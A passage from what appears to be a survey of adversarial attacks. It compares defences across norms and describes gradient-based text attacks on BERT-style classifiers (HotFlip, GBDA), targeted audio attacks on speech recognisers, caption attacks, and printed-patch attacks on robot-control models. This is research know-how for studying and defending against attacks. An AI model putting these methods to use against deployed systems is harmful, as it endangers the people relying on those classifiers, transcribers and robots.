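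Changing one pixel by 0.2 reaches the first classifier's boundary, so the distance to it is 0.2 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For the second classifier, an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel and needs to change each by only 1/(784 × 0.05), or about 0.026. An ℓ1 attacker needs a total change of 1/0.05, or 20. The first classifier is therefore almost eight times as robust as the second in ℓ∞, but only a hundredth as robust in ℓ1.

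Scionis and colleagues found the same pattern in real defences. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 models in four norms, including some that their developers had trained on adversarial examples in one norm. The table shows robust accuracy for six of the models at budgets of 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. For ℓ0, which has no standard budget, it shows each model's rank over a range of budgets.

| Norm used in training | Rank in ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
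|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1st | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ1 | 3rd | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ2, a ResNet-18 network | 5th | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ∞, a ResNet-18 network | 19th | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ∞, the top-ranked model in that norm | 13th | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 2nd | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The two ResNet-18 networks come from the same paper, so they make the fairest comparison. Training against ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 attacks raised robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks by 13 percentage points but lowered it against ℓ1 attacks by 39.

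Both models trained on ℓ∞ attacks still do fairly well against ℓ2 attacks, perhaps partly because of the sizes of the budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget in this test. But the ℓ1 budget is large enough to change a dozen values from zero to full brightness, which is nothing like the changes used to train these models.

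Training on several norms doesn't remove the problem. Maini and colleagues trained the model in the last row against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. Its lowest figure is 36.0%, compared with 43.6% for the ResNet-18 network trained only on ℓ2. Differences in architecture or training data could explain that gap, so combined training may still be useful.

An attacker who can choose the norm for each image may succeed more often than any single figure in a row suggests, because an image is safe only if it withstands attacks under every norm. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Against the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, even where average robustness had improved. Worst-case accuracy depends on which attack strengths a benchmark includes.

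Talluri also built a testing tool that covers ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and spatial changes, among others. In its tests of leading CIFAR-10 defences, average and worst-case robustness differed by 23.5 percentage points. An average over attack types can therefore make a defence look much safer than it is against an attacker who picks the most damaging type.

### When a defence separates close relatives

Attacks with nearly the same algorithm and the same norm can fare differently against a defence. *CausAdv* (2024) presents a detector that scores how much each of a network's filters contributes to the answer. On ImageNet with a budget of 8 brightness levels, it detected all the adversarial images from the basic iterative method but missed some from PGD. It detected every PGD image when the budget rose to 16 levels.

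In their standard forms, the basic iterative method and PGD differ only in PGD's random start. Implementations can also differ in step size and number of steps, so this result doesn't prove that the random start made PGD harder to detect. It does mean that a detector's success against the basic iterative method is weak evidence of how well it will detect PGD at the same budget.

### Which attacks add something new?

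Combining attacks, as Scionis and colleagues did with minimum-norm attacks, is another way to test for similarity. If a second attack never finds a smaller perturbation than the first, running it wastes computation. Their selection procedure starts with no attacks and adds passes step by step where they bring the largest improvement per pass.

The combinations were chosen on 17 defended models and tested on 13 others. The average scores for the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the combinations were not just tailored to the first group.

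In ℓ2, a combination of attacks using 4,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test models across a range of perturbation budgets. AutoAttack needed up to about 7,000 passes on these models to test a single budget. It scored 0.13 percentage points higher than the combination on the remaining model, which was trained against ℓ0 attacks. The combination's largest lead was 3.1 points, on an ImageNet model.

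The selected attacks differ by norm:

| Norm | Passes for each attack | Passes spent on random restarts |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 3,200, PDPGD 600, FMN 200 | 2,400 |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin 2,900, PDPGD 800, FMN 300 | 1,500 |
| ℓ2 | APGDmin 1,600, PDGD 1,400, ALMA 1,000 | 1,700 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDmin 3,200, FMN 800 | 1,800 |

PDGD and ALMA, like PDPGD, adjust the balance between a small perturbation and a wrong answer as they run.

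DDN is the most surprising omission. It shared first place in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench, but the selection procedure gave it no passes, even with a total of 12,000. A strong attack can be redundant if the others already find perturbations that are just as small. The procedure compares only the sizes of perturbations, so its result doesn't show that DDN's look like those of the other attacks. It also adds attacks one step at a time, so it could miss a combination in which DDN would have been useful.

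Random restarts took between 38% and 60% of the passes. Running the same attack again from a new starting point often helped more than running a different attack for the first time. In ℓ∞, for example, the procedure used 1,700 passes for restarts of APGDmin with the DLR loss and none for PDPGD, which it added only in the largest combination. It also selected APGDmin with both the cross-entropy and DLR losses in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Changing the starting point or the loss can therefore reveal errors that a differently named algorithm would miss.

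All the attacks in this pool follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can't reliably test a defence that hides its gradients or contains steps without usable gradients. Attacks that complement each other elsewhere could all fail against such a defence. AutoAttack is partly protected against this because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

### Distinctions missing from the three axes

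The taxonomy of Wu and colleagues has separate rows for dense or sparse, additive or non-additive, and sample-specific or sample-agnostic perturbations, but none for the norm, although the defence results above vary more with the norm than with anything else. An ℓ1 attack and an ℓ∞ attack can both be digital, optimisation-based and untargeted, yet the top-ranked ℓ∞ defence kept 66.7% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack and 7.8% against the ℓ1 attack.

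A dense attack can follow the gradient for every pixel, but a sparse attack also has to decide which pixels to change. The simplest form of JSMA looks for pixels that would raise the target class's output and lower the combined output of the other classes. It scores each pixel by multiplying the sizes of these two effects, or gives it zero if either effect goes the wrong way.

In the two-input example with B as the target, raising x₁ lowers B's logit, so x₁ scores zero. Raising x₂ increases B's logit at a rate of 4 and lowers C's at a rate of 12, so x₂ scores 48. JSMA then raises x₂ to its maximum of 1, which gives B a logit of 1. The perturbation, (0, 0.5), changes only one input but far exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. A defence that limits the effect of small changes to all inputs may not stop a large change to one.

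A patch is also sparse, but its changed pixels lie side by side, which makes it practical to print. The scattered pixels of a digital sparse attack would be hard to reproduce on an object. So we can't tell from sparsity alone whether an attack could be made physical.

**Additive or spatial.** stAdv, a 2018 attack, moves pixels instead of recolouring them. It gives each pixel a small displacement and takes the brightness from the displaced position. If that position falls between pixels, stAdv blends the nearest ones, so brightness changes gradually with displacement and the attacker can compute a gradient. A penalty on differences between neighbouring displacements keeps the image smooth. stAdv still searches using gradients and can be targeted or untargeted, so the three axes group it with PGD and C&W.

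A picture that resists changes to its pixel values may not resist spatial changes, and vice versa. At (0.5, 0.5), both pixels have the same brightness, so moving them around changes nothing, but PGD succeeds with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. The classifier labels (0.75, 0.4) as A, and no ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.2 changes that because the nearest border is 0.23 away. Swapping the two pixels to get (0.4, 0.75), however, gives B a logit of 0.3 and changes the label. stAdv's penalty would discourage a complete swap, but this is the simplest spatial change that a two-pixel picture allows.

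Ambati and colleagues tested 13 attacks, including two that make universal perturbations, which are shared across images. One of the two was based on DeepFool and the other on a trained generator. In a plot of the features that the attack classifier had learned, the universal perturbations from both methods formed one clear cluster, while DeepFool's perturbations for single images overlapped with those of C&W. Sharing a perturbation across images was therefore easier to recognise than the use of DeepFool.

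Ambati and colleagues attribute the cluster to the requirement that one perturbation work on many images. It therefore can't depend on the outline of any particular object. A printed patch must meet a similar requirement, so in this respect it is more like a digital universal perturbation than the perturbation PGD computes for a single photograph.

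## Does the classification carry over to text, speech and multimodal models?

The distinction between digital and physical attacks carries over almost unchanged, because a room and a microphone distort a sound much as a printer and a camera distort a picture. The distinction between optimising each input separately and training a generator also holds, though optimising text needs new methods because words can't change gradually. The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks needs the most revision, because a sentence or a robot's movement can be wrong in many more ways than a label can. Wu and colleagues built their scheme around image classification and cover other uses in a separate part of their survey.

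### Why a small gradient step fails on text

A language model splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. It then looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to these numbers, but a small step along it almost always ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any token.

Suppose the example classifier's two inputs are the embedding of one word, from a vocabulary of four. The clean input is "oak", at (0.5, 0.5). PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 moves the input to (0.3, 0.7), which the classifier labels B, but no word has that embedding. The nearest word is "elm", at (0.4, 0.6), which the classifier still labels A. The attacker therefore has to choose among words whose embeddings are farther from "oak".

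### HotFlip: ranking the possible swaps

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to rank these jumps. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and the others are 0. Swapping character a for character b changes two entries, so the estimated rise in the loss is

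∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap in the text. Measuring the true loss would take a separate forward pass for each swap.

For whole words, the estimate equals the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two embeddings. In the four-word example it gives:

| Replacement for "oak" | Embedding | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss | New answer |
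|---|---|---|---|---|
| elm | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.18 | 0.23 | A |
| ash | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.27 | 0.53 | B |
| fir | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.08 | 1.60 | C |

The attacker would pick "ash", which works. But "fir" raises the loss most, and the estimate ranks it last because the slopes at "oak" are unreliable for estimating the loss at a point so far away.

HotFlip uses a beam search to make several changes, keeping the most promising sequences of swaps and recomputing the gradient before extending them. The budget limits the number of changed characters, so it is an ℓ0 limit.

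Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's prediction from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. When success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic, the attack still succeeded on more than 90% of articles. When the required confidence was 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. People still understood the altered articles, and their median accuracy at sorting them fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

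Word swaps were much less successful. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review also changes the correct label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not change very common words. With one or two swaps, they could create adversarial examples for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

HotFlip's defence experiments suggest that embeddings between tokens are a poor substitute for real text in training. Training a news classifier on HotFlip's altered articles reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, while adding adversarial noise to the embeddings during training reduced it only to 87.4%.

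### GBDA: making the choice of token continuous

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoided long jumps between embeddings by optimising probabilities. Their attack, GBDA, assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position in the text. The model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. A small change in the probabilities moves the average only slightly, so gradient descent works.

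In the four-word example, a mixture of 80% "ash" and 20% "oak" has the embedding (0.58, 0.82), which the classifier labels B. An attacker who draws a real word from this mixture gets "ash" four times in five and otherwise gets "oak", the clean input. GBDA narrows this gap between mixtures and real text with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise and sharpens the probabilities so that each mixture is close to a single token. After the optimisation, the attacker draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one that fools the model.

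On the collection of news articles that HotFlip used, GBDA reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 95.1% to 2.5%. BERT-Attack, a black-box method that replaces words one at a time, reduced it to 10.6%. GBDA took about 20 seconds per text, roughly as long as BERT-Attack. GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them.

Even a digital text attack must still work after its tokens are converted to text and split into tokens again. GBDA may choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", but a model that receives the word "juicy" may split it into "juic" and "y". Such changes affected about 2% of tokens and rarely undid the attack. The splitting follows a known rule, like rounding in an image file, so the attacker can check the result in advance.

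GBDA is optimisation-based under Wu's definition, because the attacker must solve a new optimisation problem for each text. Serban and colleagues might call it generative, since it learns a distribution and draws examples from it. Wu's definition is more useful here because it explains why the attack takes 20 seconds.

According to *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), GBDA was then the only known white-box attack on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Universal attacks on text add the same short snippet to any input. For chat models, researchers have studied both separate optimisation for each prompt and trained generators, so the distinction between optimisation and learning carries over to text.

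### Targeting a whole sentence in speech recognition

An untargeted attack on a speech recogniser can succeed by causing a spelling mistake. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give the example of "test sentence" becoming "test sentense", which is little use to an attacker. They therefore focused on targeted attacks, which make the network transcribe a recording as an exact phrase chosen in advance.

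They attacked DeepSpeech, which divides each second of sound into 50 frames and gives every character a probability in each frame. It forms a phrase by merging repeated characters and then deleting a blank symbol (–), so "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Many different sequences can produce the same phrase, so the phrase's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those sequences. The attack minimises the negative logarithm of this sum, called the CTC loss, plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation.

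Carlini and Wagner chose ten wrong phrases at random for each of 100 recordings, and their attack produced the exact phrase every time. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels below the recording's, or about 3% of its height. This measure is the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm relative to the recording's, on a logarithmic scale.

The size of the perturbation depended on the target, as it does with image classes. A perturbation more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech could make the network transcribe nothing, but making it transcribe classical music as a chosen phrase took one only 20 decibels quieter than the music. Each extra character in the target phrase added about 0.1 decibels to the perturbation.

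A second loss stopped optimising characters that already matched the target, which made the average perturbation 7 decibels quieter. This loss was guaranteed to work only if the system chose the most likely character in every frame. With a beam search, which compares whole phrases, the transcription was often close to the target but not exact. An attacker who wants an exact sentence therefore also needs to know how the system turns probabilities into text.

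FGSM could cause transcription errors but not produce a chosen phrase. Its single step lowered the CTC loss at first, but the loss soon levelled off.

### Targeting a caption or a few of its words

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, attacked Show-and-Tell, a model that writes captions for photographs. The model captioned one of their altered photographs of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." They also tried a looser target, in which the caption only had to contain certain keywords in any order. They took the target captions and keywords from the model's captions for other photographs, to be sure the model could produce them.

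| Target | Success rate | Average ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| exact caption | 95.8% | 2.21 |
| one keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 |
| two keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 |
| three keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 |

Pixel values in this test ran from −1 to 1, so the sizes would be half as large on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

Attacks targeting two or three keywords needed a larger average perturbation than attacks targeting a whole caption. Any image that receives the full target caption also receives its keywords, so the smallest perturbation that produces the keywords can't be larger than the smallest one that produces the caption. The larger average therefore probably comes from the search. An exact caption specifies the position of each word, but a keyword attack has to find the positions during the search, and two keywords can compete for the same one.

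The keyword target falls between targeted and untargeted aims, because many different captions count as a success, but a wrong caption without the keyword does not. The office intruder who can get in by passing as any employee has a similar aim.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether attacking only the image network inside the captioner would be enough. C&W and the basic iterative method made that network give the chosen label every time, but the caption mentioned the label or a related broader term for only 22.4% of the images with C&W and 34.5% with the basic iterative method. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to compute gradients through the whole model.

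### What can replace the norm?

Text attacks usually limit either the number of edits or the change in meaning. Guo and colleagues point out that adding the word "not" is a single edit but can reverse a sentence's meaning. Tabular data has the same problem. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, changing "employed" to "unemployed" on a loan application alters only one entry, but the lender would be right to change its decision. They recommend checking instead that the altered record is valid, keeps its meaning and looks plausible to an expert.

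GBDA uses two other language models to limit changes to the text. It uses one to penalise unnatural text and the other to penalise differences in meaning, which it measures by comparing contextual word embeddings. Without the first penalty, the attack tended to produce nonsense words.

These penalties don't always preserve the right answer. In one of GBDA's published successes, the model classifies whether two sentences contradict each other. The first says that pesticide levels should not exceed official criteria values where these are available, and the second begins "There is no assigned value". GBDA changes "no" to "varying", and the model's output is no longer "contradiction". A person might well change their answer too, in which case the new text isn't an adversarial example. GBDA's low accuracy figures may therefore count some correct answers as errors, and a test with human readers,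 like HotFlip's, would show how many.

A model of human hearing is a better substitute for the norm. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Its attack computes how loud an added sound can be at each frequency and moment before a listener would notice it, and penalises only the part of the perturbation above that threshold, so the perturbation can be fairly loud where the speech hides it.

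The attack produced the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings tested. In a listening study, people heard noise in 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the clean ones, compared with 66% of recordings altered by Carlini and Wagner's method. The differences were easier to hear side by side, where listeners judged a clean and an altered recording identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same recording.

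For pictures, a diffusion model can replace the norm. The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* adds noise to an ordinary picture, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise in 200 steps. At each step, the attacker nudges the picture towards the chosen error, then mixes in some of the version the model would have produced without the attack. A larger share of that version keeps the resulting patch closer to the original picture. Unlike a budget ε, this share doesn't guarantee a maximum distance.

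### Sound played through the air

Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. The perturbation had to be about 10 decibels louder for the recordings to work with a small amount of random noise added, and about 15 decibels louder for them to work after MP3 compression.

Qin and colleagues used EOT to make their attack work despite echoes. They computed perturbations using 1,000 simulated rooms, with different sizes and positions for the speaker and microphone, and tested them in 100 other simulated rooms. The recognition system transcribed the target sentence exactly in 63% to 65% of cases, and in about 50% when they also tried to hide the perturbation. Perturbations computed without the simulated rooms never worked. The rooms also made clean recordings hard to recognise, and the system transcribed only 31% of them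 without a mistake.

Robust perturbations were also much easier to hear. Listeners noticed noise in 83% of the recordings meant to be both robust and hidden, and in 6% of the clean ones. Even these robust recordings did not work when played in a real room. Qin and colleagues describe earlier attacks that did work in a real room, including one by Yakura and Sakuma that was effective for phrases of two or three words. These attacks often used larger perturbations, and one perturbation was louder than the original sound. Physical attacks on images involve a similar trade-off between robustness and visibility.

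### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA are open to physical attack in the same way as a road-sign classifier, because anyone who can place a printed patch in front of the camera can change their input. It is less clear what counts as a targeted attack on these models.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* uses a targeted loss, which raises the average probability, across many scenes and instructions, of a movement the attacker chose. But its benchmark success rate counts every failed task, including those the robot would have failed without a patch. Even the white-box attack's 100% success rate therefore doesn't show how often the robot made the chosen movement.

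Counting failures can also hide differences between aims. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* compares three earlier patch attacks in simulation, with the attacker seeing only the first 40 frames of a task. The two untargeted attacks caused failures in about 56% and 55% of trials on average, and the targeted one in 55%. The paper's own untargeted attack reached 81%. Its loss is unusual because neither of its two parts depends on a right or wrong answer. One part draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, and the other makes the arm's path more sharply curved.

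An attacker can choose the target after computing the patch. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues trained a patch to change the internal signals that a robot-control model uses to compute its movements. The loss does not specify an object or a movement. The attacker selects an object by putting the patch underneath it.

Liu and colleagues tested this in simulation with a square patch 25 centimetres wide and 400 trials per condition. The table shows the share of tasks completed by FastWAM, the model they had white-box access to, and by LaWAM, which they did not use to compute the patch. The last row shows results for the better of their two patches.

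| Condition | FastWAM | LaWAM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| Random pattern under the object | 62.3% | 92.3% |
| Optimised patch under the object | 32.5% | 36.8% |

For FastWAM, the random pattern accounts for more than half of the drop. Position mattered even more than the pattern. With the optimised patches at three fixed spots on the table, FastWAM's success rate was still between 73% and 86%, so they did less harm there than a random pattern did under the object. The random pattern barely affected LaWAM, so LaWAM's failures are better evidence of an adversarial effect.

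Liu and colleagues tested the choice of target on six tasks in which the robot had to handle two objects, moving the patch from the first object to the second. Across five models, the robot completed only 7 of 300 trials with the better patch. It had handled the first object correctly in 90% of the failures, which suggests that the patch mainly disrupted its handling of the second. This may be partly because the robot handled the first object first, and could finish with it before the patch had any effect. They also report that printed copies disrupted a real robot.
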